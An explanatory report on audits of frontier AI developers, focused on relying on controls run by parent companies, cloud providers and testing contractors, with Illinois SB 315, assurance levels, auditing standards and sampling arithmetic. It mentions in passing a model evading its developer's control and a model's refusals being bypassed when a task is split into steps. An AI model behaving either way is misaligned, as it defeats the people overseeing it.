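# Reliance on Parent-Company and Third-Party Controls in Audits of AI Developers

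## Who audits AI developers, and why the controls may belong to another company

An audit is an independent examination that ends in a written conclusion about whether an organisation's claims are true and whether it meets the requirements that apply to it. Companies that train large AI models have begun to face audits of their safety and security practices. Illinois will make these audits compulsory for the largest developers from 2028, and in September 2026 six technology companies promised to bring in outside auditors voluntarily. The auditor's client is normally one legal entity, the developer that trains the model, but the safeguards the auditor has to examine often extend beyond that entity to other companies.

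An auditor may need to check a developer's published commitment to protect its unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Anyone who copied the weights could run the model on their own machines, so the auditor asks who can copy them. The developer's head of security provides a list of engineers with access and a rule that two people must approve any transfer, both of which the auditor can check on the spot. But the engineers log in through accounts that the developer's parent company issues and cancels, and administrators at the parent can reset any of them. The weights are stored in a data centre belonging to a cloud company, whose technicians can reach the machines. A contractor that tests the model before release keeps a copy on its own servers. The list of engineers is accurate, but it is perhaps half of the answer. The rest has to come from three companies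 that did not hire the auditor and may have no obligations to the auditor.

### What an auditor tests, and how sure the conclusion is

The two-person rule is a control, meaning a procedure or mechanism that should prevent or detect a specified failure. An auditor judges its design by asking whether it would stop an improper copy if everyone followed it. The design would be weak if, for example, both approvers reported to the person asking for the copy. The auditor judges its operating effectiveness by asking whether it worked throughout a period, such as January to December. To find out, the auditor samples the year's transfers, checks that both approvals came before the files moved, and looks for transfers that bypassed the procedure. A policy document and a conversation may be enough to judge the design, but judging operating effectiveness requires logs, and whoever runs the control usually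 keeps them.

Auditors use "assurance" to mean the confidence that a conclusion gives its readers. In established practice outside AI, it commonly comes in two levels, limited and reasonable. For limited assurance, the auditor does less testing, relies more on what managers report, and concludes only that nothing came to light to suggest that the claim is wrong. For reasonable assurance, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state with high confidence, though not certainty, that the claim holds in all material respects.

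The grade makes a practical difference for the weights. An auditor who has not seen the cloud company's access log could still honestly report that nothing suggested improper copying. To reach a positive conclusion about who can copy the weights, the auditor also needs some reason to believe that the cloud company's controls worked. Auditors use the term reliance for basing part of a conclusion on a control that another organisation runs, or on someone else's test of that control. Financial auditors have done this for decades.

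### Who does the work at present

Few outsiders have examined these controls closely. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, report that most third-party assessments of AI rely on public information and publicly available products. Developers that give assessors more access usually do so under individually negotiated contracts whose terms are rarely public, and they can influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. This access can still be useful. In pre-deployment testing, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found safety problems that developers then addressed before release.

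Testing a model and testing a company's controls require different skills. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes this point about the people now entering the field. Technical evaluators know model behaviour and attack scenarios, while assurance professionals know governance, internal controls and evidence, and neither background qualifies anyone to assess everything. Her firm sells AI assurance, so she has an interest in the argument, but it is fair and the opening case supports it. A specialist in eliciting dangerous capabilities from a model may not know how to check whether a parent company cancelled a departing engineer's account on time.

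### The audit duty in Illinois

Illinois is so far the only American state that requires AI developers to hire an auditor. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Senate Bill 315) became law in July 2026 and takes effect on January 1, 2027, with the audit requirement following a year later. California and New York regulate the same class of developer but do not require such audits, as the law firm Latham & Watkins notes in *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). Their laws, like parts of the European Union's AI Act, generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats independent verification as the new element in the Illinois law.

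The Act binds few companies. A frontier developer is a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Section 10 requires a large frontier developer to write, follow and publish a "frontier AI framework" for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk covers foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as help with a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. One of the framework's ten subjects is how the developer secures unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer "by internal or external parties". This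 is the question from the opening case, and the phrase "external parties" extends it beyond the developer's own staff.

Under Section 10(d), a large frontier developer must retain a third party every year to audit its compliance with Section 10, starting on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. The audit covers only "the requirements of this Section", which leaves out, for instance, the separate duty in Section 15 to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the audit more broadly, as covering compliance with the Act's obligations in general. An engrossed version of the bill, the text as it stood before final passage, has the same wording in Section 10(d) as the enacted law.

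The auditor must work in a manner "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American financial auditing, "generally accepted auditing standards" refers to a body of professional standards. Nobody has written an equivalent for the safety of AI models, and the Act does not define the phrase. It could be read broadly to include the rules that financial auditors already follow when a service provider or another company in the same group runs a control, or narrowly to require little more than general professional care. Nobody has had to choose between these readings yet, because the first compulsory audits are more than a year away.

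The auditor also needs demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with people who know frontier model safety. The developer may pay the auditor but may not tie the payment to the result. Neither may have a financial interest in the other. This clause does not mention an auditor's interest in the developer's parent or cloud provider, although a shareholding in the parent might well count as an indirect interest in the developer.

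The auditor must then report whether the developer "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The report must also describe the auditor's methods and the nature of the information reviewed. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. The Act does not specify whether the audit must provide limited or reasonable assurance. It also does not explicitly require the auditor to assess how the controls operated over the year, though it would be hard to judge from their design alone whether the developer complied with its own framework. The Attorney General can seek a penalty for each violation, capped at $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. Violations can include failing to have the audit done or failing to follow the framework.

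### Where the Act draws the developer's boundary

The Act's revenue test counts the revenue of a developer and its affiliates, but the audit duty falls on the developer alone. Affiliates are anyone who controls the developer, anyone it controls, and anyone under the same controller. A laboratory with no sales therefore meets the test if its parent (a company or foundation that controls it) earns enough. A parent and everything it controls are called a group here. On its face, the Act does not require a parent to open its own records to the auditor, even if the parent's revenue brought the developer within the Act.

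The definitions leave some room to argue otherwise. "Person" includes a "group of persons acting in concert", and a company can be a frontier developer by initiating training that another carries out. A parent that orders a training run, pays for it and decides when to release the result might therefore be a frontier developer itself, or part of one. No court has tested that reading. If it is correct, some of the parent's controls fall directly within the audit. The controls of a compute provider would still fall outside it, because a compute provider rents chips, data centres or cloud services to the developer and typically has no say in which models its customers train.

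The Act also does not specify who must give the auditor access to evidence. It provides only that the auditor "shall be granted access to all materials reasonably necessary" for the work. The next sentence lets the developer impose security measures, such as limiting note-taking or requiring that documents be read on its premises, and the penalties for audit failures apply only to large frontier developers. The sensible reading is therefore that the developer must grant access. It can hand over what it holds and ask its parent and its compute provider for the rest. A compute provider can refuse without violating the Act, and whether either company must comply depends on contracts and corporate control.

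Contractors appear once in the audit clause. The assessment of internal controls must include the developer's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for implementation by the developer, its employees and its contractors. A cloud company or a testing firm is presumably a contractor in this sense, so the auditor has to consider whether a senior person at the developer has the authority to make such firms follow the framework. This requirement concerns the developer's supervision. The clause does not clearly require anyone to test whether the cloud company's own technicians followed their access rules.

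The text also has no provision on whether an auditor may use another auditor's report on the parent or the compute provider, how recent such a report must be, or what to conclude when the auditor can't get the evidence. An auditor who never saw the cloud company's records would have to disclose that, at least indirectly, when describing the information reviewed. Readers of the public copy might still miss it, because the developer may redact whatever it needs to in order to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity, provided that it describes the character and justification of the redaction as far as those concerns permit.

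State officials will soon know more about developers' owners than about their suppliers. Under Section 18 of the Act, as the Illinois General Assembly passed it, large frontier developers must file a disclosure statement from January 2027. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the statement lists everyone with a beneficial interest of 5% or more in the developer, along with former holders from the preceding five years. If the owner or ultimate parent is publicly traded, the threshold rises to 50%. Anthropic registered for an initial public offering in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Illinois Gov. JB Pritzker calls for federal AI regulations*, and going public might shorten the list it has to file. The section does not list compute providers among the required items, although the state agency in charge can require further information. An auditor in Illinois will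 therefore have to begin by asking the developer where its models physically run and which companies can access them.

### The White House accord and other commitments

At the federal level, the commitments are voluntary. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes its four layers. Each company is to have internal controls that monitor its models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems, an independent external auditor, and an independent board committee that oversees the other three layers and receives the reports.

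Under the accord, as quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor must assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". This wording is close to that used for operating effectiveness, but the accord gives no period over which the controls must have worked. It also allows an "evaluator" to do the work instead of an auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord appoints no common auditor and sets no single testing method. The signatories are to work out standards among themselves at regular meetings. Desai adds that the accord leaves open who is qualified to do the work and what independence requires. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise with assessments of very different rigour. She also warns that customers may mistake a favourable report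 with a narrow scope for an endorsement of the whole system. A report that covered only the developer's own staff and offices would make that mistake more likely.

The accord is no clearer than the Illinois Act about which entities count as part of a company. Google is a subsidiary of Alphabet, and the reported wording does not specify whether the independent committee should sit on the subsidiary's board or the parent's. That choice determines who receives an auditor's unwelcome finding about a control that the parent runs.

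California's new laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, create a validation process for AI auditors, according to a brief description by Crowell & Moring. This could partly address Desai's complaint about qualifications, but a validated auditor would still need permission to enter a cloud company's data centre.

Several bipartisan proposals in Congress would make independent audits mandatory, but Tam noted in *United States* in November 2026 that none had become law. If one does, Illinois can designate it as a law that developers may comply with instead of the state's own, provided its audit and reporting requirements are substantially equivalent or stricter. The federal law's treatment of evidence from parent companies and compute providers could therefore determine how Illinois treats it too.

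### Four proposed levels of assurance

None of these laws and promises sets how deep an audit should go. The most detailed proposal comes from Brundage and colleagues, who describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). Their paper advocates frontier AI auditing, and several of its authors work for organisations that evaluate models, so its case for audits is not neutral. The levels are useful anyway because the paper specifies, for each one, what the auditor sees and what could still go undetected.

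| Level | Length | Main evidence | What could escape it | Readiness and cost, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions of the model; company documents and attestations; interviews with key staff | Undisclosed systems; gaps between documents and practice; deliberate concealment | Achievable already; about $300,000 to $600,000 |
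| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Partial access to model internals; samples of logs; records of how the company allocates compute; interviews across departments | Problems in areas outside the sample; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026; about $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Full access to all models; continuous monitoring; authority to examine any system, process or decision | Compromised monitoring; collusion among several parties; compromised hardware supply chains | Possibly early 2027; several million dollars a year |
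| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; signed statements by chips about the software they run; short-notice inspections of facilities | Entirely new methods of evasion; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Possibly late 2027; several million dollars a year |

The paper describes its cost figures as loose and very uncertain, and its dates for the two highest levels assumed that large investments would begin soon. It calls for every frontier developer to start at AAL-1 and for the companies closest to the state of the art to reach AAL-2 soon. At AAL-1, the lowest level, auditors take the company's statements largely at face value, and the paper concedes that such work would not count as an audit under some standards in other fields. A typical conclusion at AAL-1 would be that a three-week evaluation found no evidence of a particular dangerous capability. At AAL-2, the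 auditor could report that it had reproduced the company's evaluations and confirmed that the company followed its release procedure.

The Illinois duty does not correspond to any one level. To assess internal controls in detail and judge whether a developer kept to its own framework, an auditor would probably need the records and interviews of AAL-2. AAL-3 requires payment to come from a source other than the audited company, whereas Illinois lets the developer pay. Brundage and colleagues also warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks as systems change, and they want findings to lapse when the assumptions behind them fail, while Illinois requires one audit a year.

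The auditor in the opening case risks making what the paper calls an abstraction error, a wrong conclusion that comes from treating a partial or simplified unit as if it were enough to judge the whole. The paper mostly discusses evaluators who test a model and then draw conclusions about the company that built it. An auditor makes the same error by testing only the developer's share of a control and drawing conclusions about the whole control when another company operates the rest.

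Each step up the scale makes that missing part harder to do without. At AAL-1, the auditor can accept the developer's description of its cloud arrangements. At AAL-2, the auditor wants records of compute use, and the developer may have only its own copy to compare with the provider's. At AAL-3, the auditor has the authority to examine any system, process or decision. A developer can grant that authority over its own affairs, but over its parent's or its landlord's only if they agree. At AAL-4, the auditors inspect physical facilities at short notice and take sample chips apart to look for tampering. If the developer rents its computing power, the facilities and the chips belong to another company.

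## What it means to rely on another organisation's controls

An auditor with no right to enter a rented data centre can still reach a conclusion about the model weights inside it, but how well founded that conclusion is depends on what the auditor did instead. People use the word "reliance" for at least four acts: testing the other organisation's control, using a report by an auditor who tested it, naming that auditor and dividing responsibility for the conclusion, and accepting the developer's word that the control exists without anyone testing it.

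### Four acts that go by the name of reliance

The auditor can test the controls directly. In the opening case, this means going to the cloud company, drawing a sample of its technicians' visits to the machines that hold the weights, and checking each visit against an approved work order. If the auditor lacks the skills, another firm can do this on the auditor's behalf. The Financial Reporting Council's *ISA (UK) 402* (2018) is the British standard for auditing a company that uses an outside service provider. Under it, an auditor who expects the provider's controls to be working must test them, have another auditor test them, or obtain a report on how they operated over a period. The standard covers audits of financial statements, so it applies to model weights only by analogy, though the analogy is close.

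A cloud company with thousands of customers has good reason to prefer a single assurance report for all of them and their auditors. It hires its own auditor to test the controls and write the report. The developer's auditor then depends on someone else's choices about what to test and how, but keeps full responsibility for the conclusion. Under the Financial Reporting Council standard, an auditor giving a clean opinion must not mention the other auditor's work unless the law requires it. A reader of that opinion therefore cannot tell whether the auditor visited the provider or relied on the report. In Illinois, the auditor's required account of methods should show which it did, at least before the account is redacted.

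*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes between re-running a developer's model evaluations and reviewing the methods on paper. A paper review cannot catch mistakes that emerge only when someone runs the test. The same is presumably true for tests of a cloud company's controls. From a report, the developer's auditor can see that the sample was too small, but probably not that the tester pulled the log for the wrong building.

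American auditors of listed companies can also pass part of the responsibility to another firm. Under *AS 1206*, a standard set by the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the lead auditor may name the other firm, identify the part of the company it audited, and give an opinion on that part "based solely on the report of Firm ABC". The other firm must confirm in writing that it is independent and licensed, and must state that it followed PCAOB standards. The lead auditor must also disclose how large the other firm's part is, for instance as a percentage of total assets. A lead auditor who cannot meet the conditions has to do the work directly, qualify or withhold the opinion, or withdraw from the audit. The SEC (2022), the American securities regulator, describes such divisions of responsibility as "relatively uncommon".

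This arrangement would be hard to copy for AI developers. It covers parts of a company, such as subsidiaries and divisions, but a cloud supplier is not part of the developer. A bigger difficulty is the percentage, which shows investors how much of the balance sheet another firm audited. There is no comparable unit for the security of model weights, since a single server can hold a complete copy. Brundage and colleagues propose instead that a lead auditor take responsibility for the whole audit, even if it uses specialist subcontractors. That seems a better fit when a failure at one organisation can expose all of the weights.

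The documents a developer offers to support its word may not show that a control worked. For example, its contract with the cloud company might restrict technicians' access, but that shows only that the cloud company promised to restrict it. Under the British standard, the auditor should read such terms and ask managers whether the provider has reported any fraud or breach of the law. The answers help the auditor decide what to test, but they are not on the standard's list of acceptable evidence that the controls worked. Under the PCAOB's *AS 1101*, an auditor who wants to rely on a control is likewise expected to test it. An auditor can still report what the developer said, provided the report presents it as the developer's statement. Audits at the lowest assurance level largely do this.

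### Five premises

Suppose the auditor has real evidence, from a visit or a report, that a control at the cloud company worked. A conclusion about the developer needs five premises:

1. The control that someone tested is the one that protects this developer's asset.
2. The control covers every route to the failure.
3. It worked throughout the period.
4. The tester was competent and independent.
5. The developer's own matching controls also work.

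This way of setting out the argument does not come from an auditing standard, though the Financial Reporting Council has requirements close to four of the premises. It deals with routes to a failure mainly where a provider has its own suppliers. The examples below are hypothetical unless a source is named.

**The right control.** This premise holds if, for example, the report lists the data centre where the developer keeps its weights and describes tests of technicians' access at that site. It fails if the report covers the cloud company's ordinary public service while the developer trains on a dedicated cluster in a new building with different staff. Everything in the report could then be true without any of it concerning the weights. Company names and logos would be the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell the cases apart.

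**Every route.** Suppose the developer stores its weights only in encrypted form, and a single service holds the key. If the failure in question is someone reading the stored files, a control over that service covers every route, provided no unencrypted copy exists elsewhere. In the opening case, the testing contractor has an unencrypted copy on its own servers, so the weights could leak from there even if the cloud company's controls worked perfectly. Customers are another possible route. Brundage and colleagues mention custom weights that developers transfer to data centres under a customer's control. A provider's own suppliers can create further routes. If a report leaves out a supplier whose services matter to the audit, the British standard requires the auditor to obtain evidence about that supplier separately.

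One premise of relying on another organisation's controls is that they worked for the whole period being audited. An auditor examining January to December would like a report that covers the same months, with samples from throughout the year. A report that ends in September doesn't cover the last three months, and the premise fails if the cloud company replaced its access system in October and the new one let former technicians in. Auditors following the British standard have to consider the length of the period tested and the time that has passed since the tests. A report on the design of controls at a single date can't support this premise at all.

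Relying on another organisation's controls assumes that whoever tested them was competent and independent. A firm with no financial tie to the cloud company, whose staff have audited data-centre access for years, would normally meet both conditions. A team inside the parent that reports to the executive in charge of the control would not be independent, however skilled its members. Gaps in competence can be harder to notice. For example, a tester who knows door and badge controls well may not realise that an administrator can read a machine's memory remotely. The Financial Reporting Council requires the auditor to be satisfied with the tester's competence, its independence from the provider, and the standards under which it issued the report.

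Some of a parent company's controls work only if the developer does its part. Suppose the parent cancels a departing engineer's account within an hour of hearing from the developer. If the developer reports each departure on the engineer's last day, and a sample of departures confirms that it did so all year, the two controls work together. If the developer sends one list a month, an engineer could keep access for weeks even though the parent's control worked as designed. Auditors call the developer's part a complementary user entity control, where "user entity" means the customer. Where such a control matters, the auditor has to test it too, and can usually do so at the developer's own offices.

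The premises not about the developer's part of the arrangement concern other organisations, to which the auditor may have little access. The auditor will seldom be certain of any of these premises, so it helps to know how serious a mistake about each would be.

### What a wrong assumption does to audit risk

Financial auditors think about this cost with the audit risk model. Audit risk is the risk that an auditor gives an inappropriate opinion on statements that contain a material error. The usual simplified form of the model is:

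audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

For model weights, the claim under audit might be that nobody made an unauthorised copy. Inherent risk is the chance that the claim would be false if there were no controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls would neither prevent an unauthorised copy nor detect it in time. Detection risk is the chance that the auditor's own search for such copies would miss one.

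Suppose the auditor will accept an audit risk of 5% and cautiously sets inherent risk at 100%. If the auditor doesn't rely on the controls, control risk is also 100%, and the direct search may miss a copy only 5% of the time. If the auditor believes the controls would stop nine out of ten unauthorised copies, control risk falls to 10%. The search may then miss a copy 50% of the time, because 1 × 0.10 × 0.50 is still 0.05. The PCAOB's *AS 2315*, the American standard on audit sampling, illustrates both combinations in terms of financial errors.

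Now suppose that the auditor's belief came from a report on the wrong building, and that the controls over the right one did nothing. Control risk was then 100%. Because the auditor has already settled for a search that misses half the copies, the true audit risk is 1 × 1 × 0.50, or 50%, which is ten times what the auditor intended. Mistaken reliance is harmful partly because it leads the auditor to cut back work that might have exposed the mistake.

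These figures are illustrations, not measurements. Auditors estimate inherent and control risk by judgement. The PCAOB's standard on audit risk describes that risk only as "a function of" its components and doesn't specify multiplying them. In its sampling standard, the PCAOB does multiply them, with detection risk split into two parts, but it warns that the model leaves out some factors. The model also assumes that errors unrelated to sampling, such as choosing an unsuitable procedure, are negligible. Those errors, which include reading a report on the wrong building, may be the main danger when an auditor relies on another organisation's controls.

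The direct search is also harder for model weights than for money. An auditor who distrusts a bank's lending records can write to the borrowers and ask what they owe, but an auditor looking for stolen copies of the weights has no list of people to ask. Detection risk will therefore often be high, and the auditor's conclusion will depend heavily on evidence about controls.

### What a clean sample shows

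That evidence often comes from a sample. Say the cloud company's auditor checks 25 technician visits and finds an approval for every one. According to *Audit Sampling*, an older guide for American auditors, as many as 11.3% of all visits could still have lacked approval, at 95% confidence. If the auditor checks 60 visits and finds an approval for every one, that upper limit falls to 4.9%.

If 11.3% of all visits lacked approval, each randomly chosen visit would have an 88.7% chance of being in order. Assuming a large total number of visits, the chance that all 25 in the sample were in order would be 0.887 to the power of 25, or about 5%. Higher failure rates would make a clean sample even less likely, so the auditor treats them as implausible and takes 11.3% as the upper limit. A single failure among the 25 would raise the limit to 17.6%.

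Whether 60 clean items are enough depends on the failure rate the auditor can tolerate. In the PCAOB's example, an auditor who can tolerate 5% may accept a clean sample of 60, but two or more failures would make the risk too high. A tolerance of 5% can be sensible for payments, because a payment without a recorded approval is often proper, but it is harder to accept for model weights. If engineers moved files 1,000 times in a year, a limit of 4.9% would allow for up to 49 transfers without approval. Most would probably be harmless lapses, but a thief needs only one transfer to take the weights, and the company can't reverse a theft the way it can correct an accounting entry. Even 200 clean items only lower the limit to 1.5%.

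A computer can avoid this problem by comparing every transfer in the log with the list of approvals. This removes sampling error, but the auditor still depends on the log being complete. Under the sampling standard, an auditor cannot find omitted items by examining recorded ones and has to start from a source that would include them. For weights, that source might be the cloud company's record of network traffic, which gives the auditor another reason to need evidence from that company. If a provider withholds the record of a visit that the auditor selected, and no other suitable procedure is available, the auditor should ordinarily count that visit as a failure. This rule also comes from the PCAOB, and it seems worth borrowing because a provider could otherwise improve its results by withholding records.

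### Several controls at once

The weights in the opening case depend on controls at three companies besides the developer. Suppose the parent's controls over accounts, the cloud company's controls over its machines and the contractor's controls over its copy each have a 95% chance of working all year. (This 95% is the reliability of a control, not the confidence level of a sample.) Suppose also that the weights are safe only if all three work, and that the three are independent. The chance that all three work all year is then 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 86%. Even if the auditor found each control reliable on its own, there would be roughly a one-in-seven chance that at least one failed during the year.

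Independence is a strong assumption. All three companies might use the same login software, so that one flaw in it would expose all of them. Multiplying the figures would then be invalid, and whether the result was too high or too low would depend on how the controls fit together. When every control is necessary, shared causes can make the combined figure better than 86%, because more of the failures happen at the same time. If the three always failed together, all of them would work 95% of the time.

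A shared flaw is dangerous when controls are supposed to back each other up. If any one of three controls could stop a thief, and each fails independently 5% of the time, all three fail together once in 8,000 cases (0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05). But if a single flaw defeats all three, they fail together once in 20 cases, and an auditor who assumed independence would have understated the risk by a factor of 400.

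Three favourable reports that all draw on one tester's work provide little more assurance than one report. For their highest assurance level, Brundage and colleagues therefore want verification by several teams with "no shared dependencies". This is hard to achieve because the industry has few qualified assessors. An auditor who cannot achieve it should at least avoid multiplying the reports' probabilities of error as if they were independent.

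### When the tested boundary is the wrong one

All of this arithmetic is useless if the tests looked in the wrong place. This is the most serious general objection to reliance, and it follows from what Brundage and colleagues write about abstraction errors, in which an auditor takes a part as enough to judge the whole. They describe four ways this can happen:

- **Portfolio blindness.** The auditor examines a developer's best-known model while a riskier internal version escapes attention.
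- **Configuration drift.** The developer changes a filter, a tool or some other setting, and the system in use no longer matches the one the auditor tested.
- **Unsafe combinations.** A model that refuses a harmful request in an ordinary chat may still help with it when other software breaks the task into many steps.
- **Boundary mismatch.** A company protects its public product well but leaves its training machines or stored weights exposed.

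Boundary mismatch matters most here. A developer's password requirements, limits on how often customers use the model and abuse monitoring won't restrain someone who steals the weights and runs them elsewhere. An auditor who examined only the product would have checked real safeguards but missed the larger risk. The paper reports that at least two frontier AI companies have had research-related intellectual property stolen, and that there are likely many more cases.

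Reliance makes this mistake easier to make because the other organisation usually decides what is covered. A cloud company chooses which services to include in its report, probably with its ordinary customers in mind. A parent's auditor may test the systems that matter to the parent's accounts. Both can do their work correctly and still leave unexamined a backup that a testing contractor sends to a forgotten storage account. Testing larger samples won't reveal the gap, because none of the items come from that account.

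The obvious reply is that direct inspection has the same defect, since an auditor who visits a data centre also examines only certain days, rooms and records. The PCAOB accepts such uncertainty where the time and cost of examining everything outweigh the consequences of a possible error. In the proposal by Brundage and colleagues, auditors at the second level assume that the areas they sampled are representative, and those at the third assume that their monitoring works as intended. If incomplete evidence were disqualifying, no audit would be possible. A provider's own auditor, with months of access, may well see more than a visiting auditor who has two days.

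The reply refutes the claim that reliance is a uniquely defective kind of evidence, but it doesn't show that reading a report is as good as a visit. An inspector who notices an unlisted backup server can ask to see it, and can widen the search if the answer is odd. The reader of a finished report can only send questions to a company that may not answer them. The auditor therefore has to trace where the weights go and list every organisation that can reach them before opening any report, then compare that list with what each report covers. Anything on the list that no report covers remains untested. Under the British standard, an auditor who can't get enough evidence about a relevant service must modify the opinion.

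## Testing controls at the parent company

The parent company is often one of the main organisations that can reach a developer's model weights. In the opening case, the parent issues and cancels accounts for the developer's engineers and for its other subsidiaries. It probably does not want to explain the process to a different auditor for each subsidiary. Financial auditors often test a control like this once and use the result for several companies in the group. This saves a lot of work, but it is sound only if the control works the same way for the developer as for the other companies.

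### Three kinds of control at a parent

A common control works the same way in several entities of a group. For example, managers at every subsidiary might review their own staff's access each quarter, using the same rules and software. In a centralised activity, one team does the work for all the entities, such as a help desk at the parent that opens and closes all the group's accounts. An entity-level control, such as a board committee's quarterly reading of a security summary, operates at the top of an organisation and usually doesn't concern any single transaction.

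The quarterly reviews, the help desk and the committee call for different tests. For the quarterly reviews, the auditor has to check whether managers at several companies carry them out in the same way. The auditor can test the help desk in one place but also has to check that the subsidiary reports departures on time. The committee may meet four times a year, which is too few meetings to sample, so the auditor reads its papers and minutes and talks to its members.

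The main international rules on auditing groups are in *International Standard on Auditing 600 (Revised)* (ISA 600), issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) in 2022. It distinguishes direct controls, which are precise enough to address a specific risk of error, from indirect controls, which support them. The committee in the example is an indirect control. Its members could read every summary closely and still not know that a departed engineer's account stayed open for three weeks. A diligent committee may give the auditor more confidence in the parent generally, but someone still has to test the user accounts.

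### Before testing once for several companies

ISA 600 covers audits of a group's financial statements, so the auditor works for the whole group. The group's managers must acknowledge that they are responsible for giving the auditor unrestricted access to people within the group. The auditor of a single subsidiary has no such agreement with the parent. The IAASB's *Basis for Conclusions* (2022) concedes that the standard cannot enforce access even for group auditors. An AI developer's auditor can use the standard's method but needs separate permission from the parent for access.

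Under the IAASB standard, a group auditor must understand how far controls are common across the group and whether, and how, the group centralises relevant activities. For model weights, a practical first step is to follow one engineer's account from the initial request to its closure and note which company acts at each point. A chart of the group's legal entities is a poor guide to how its controls fit together. The IAASB staff explain that the board wanted to let auditors look beyond legal structure, partly because of shared service centres. An auditor could therefore treat access management as one unit, even though it spans the parent and the developer. Some commenters on the draft foresaw practical difficulties when the auditor divides the group differently from management. One likely difficulty is that no single manager can answer for the whole unit.

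The auditor then has to establish that the control is the same everywhere. The guidance in ISA 600 suggests several questions:

- Did the parent design the control centrally, and must the subsidiaries use it without changes?
- Do people with similar responsibilities and abilities run and monitor it at each company?
- Does the information it uses come from the same software?
- If it is automated, does it have the same settings at each company?

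These questions help the auditor form a judgement, and there is no pass mark. The IAASB gives the example of a group that requires every subsidiary to review overdue customer accounts each month. If the subsidiaries use different software to list those accounts, the auditor may have to reconsider whether the control is common. An AI group could have the same problem with a monthly review of unused logins. If the developer's research cluster kept its own login records, the developer's managers would follow the same review procedure as everyone else, but their list would omit the cluster's logins, which matter most.

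The auditor must next decide where to test. If a shared team handles requests in the same way whichever subsidiary sent them, the auditor may test all the requests as a single population. Under the guidance, this is justified when the transactions share the same characteristics, the related risks are the same, and the controls operate consistently. At an AI developer, the risks will often differ. The same request form may give access to a marketing database at one subsidiary and to unreleased model weights at another, and the consequences of improper access would be very different. Different lines of business and decentralised controls are also reasons to test at the subsidiary. The guidance also recommends some unpredictability in what the auditor tests and where, because it makes fraud easier to find.

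### Why a pooled sample can miss the developer

Suppose a team at the parent approves access to sensitive systems for four subsidiaries. It approved 400 requests last year, 20 of them for the AI developer. The auditor decides that the control is common, pools all 400 approvals and picks 25 at random. The chance that none of the 25 concerns the developer is

(380/400) × (379/399) × … × (356/376) ≈ 27%

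with one fraction for each approval drawn. Another 37% of samples would contain exactly one of the developer's approvals. Nearly two times out of three, then, the auditor would be drawing a conclusion about the developer from one of its approvals or from none.

This is harmless if the team treats all requests alike, because a clean result for the other subsidiaries then applies to the developer too. But a sample without any developer approvals can't show whether it does. Suppose a senior researcher at the developer complained about delays, and the team responded by approving 10 of the developer's 20 requests without checking them. Half of the developer's approvals would be defective, but only 2.5% of the pool would be. A pooled sample of 25 would miss all ten about 52% of the time.

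If the team had neglected all 20, the failure rate in the pool would still be 5%. The accounting firm EY counted an error rate of more than 5% as material in its audit of Google's app store under the European Union's Digital Services Act (Google, 2025). Under that threshold, the parent's control could fail for the developer every time and still pass, unless the auditor also weighed how serious the failures were, as EY's definition allows.

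The auditor can fix this with little extra work by separating the developer's 20 approvals from the other 380 and checking all 20, which leaves no sampling error for the developer. A smaller separate sample would help less. When EY relied on controls at Google and had other evidence, it usually sampled 10% of the population, with at most 25 items from populations above 250 and at least 5 from those below 50. Under that rule, the auditor would check five of the developer's 20 approvals. All five would be clean only about 1.6% of the time if ten of the 20 were defective, but 55% of the time if only two were.

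A larger pooled sample is a poor substitute for checking the developer's 20 approvals directly. A sample of 60 has a less than 4% chance of missing the developer altogether, but it would include only three of the developer's approvals on average. The auditor would do three times as much work and learn less about the developer.

The auditor should still sample the other 380 approvals, because the same people and software handled them. Some may concern the developer without appearing to. For example, an engineer at a sister company might have received access to the developer's storage, and the parent's records might list that approval under the sister company. The auditor should therefore sort approvals by the system they gave access to, not by the person's employer. It also helps to start from the accounts on the developer's systems and look for an approval for each one.

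### What to do about a failure at a sister company

If the sample from the other 380 includes an approval with no second signature, an auditor who planned to rely on the control has to make specific inquiries, under ISA 600's guidance, about what happened and its possible consequences. If there are more failures than expected, the auditor may need to test other controls, visit more parts of the group, or look directly for the errors that the control should have prevented.

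The cause of an exception matters more than the number of exceptions. When EY found a single exception at Google and judged it to be random, it tested more items, for instance at least 15 more after a sample of 25. When it judged an exception to be systematic, it tested no further and treated the exception as non-compliance. In the example, a missing signature would be random if one approver forgot to sign, and systematic if the software skipped the second signature for every weekend request. In the systematic case, the developer's weekend requests would also lack a second signature, even if the sample contained none of them.

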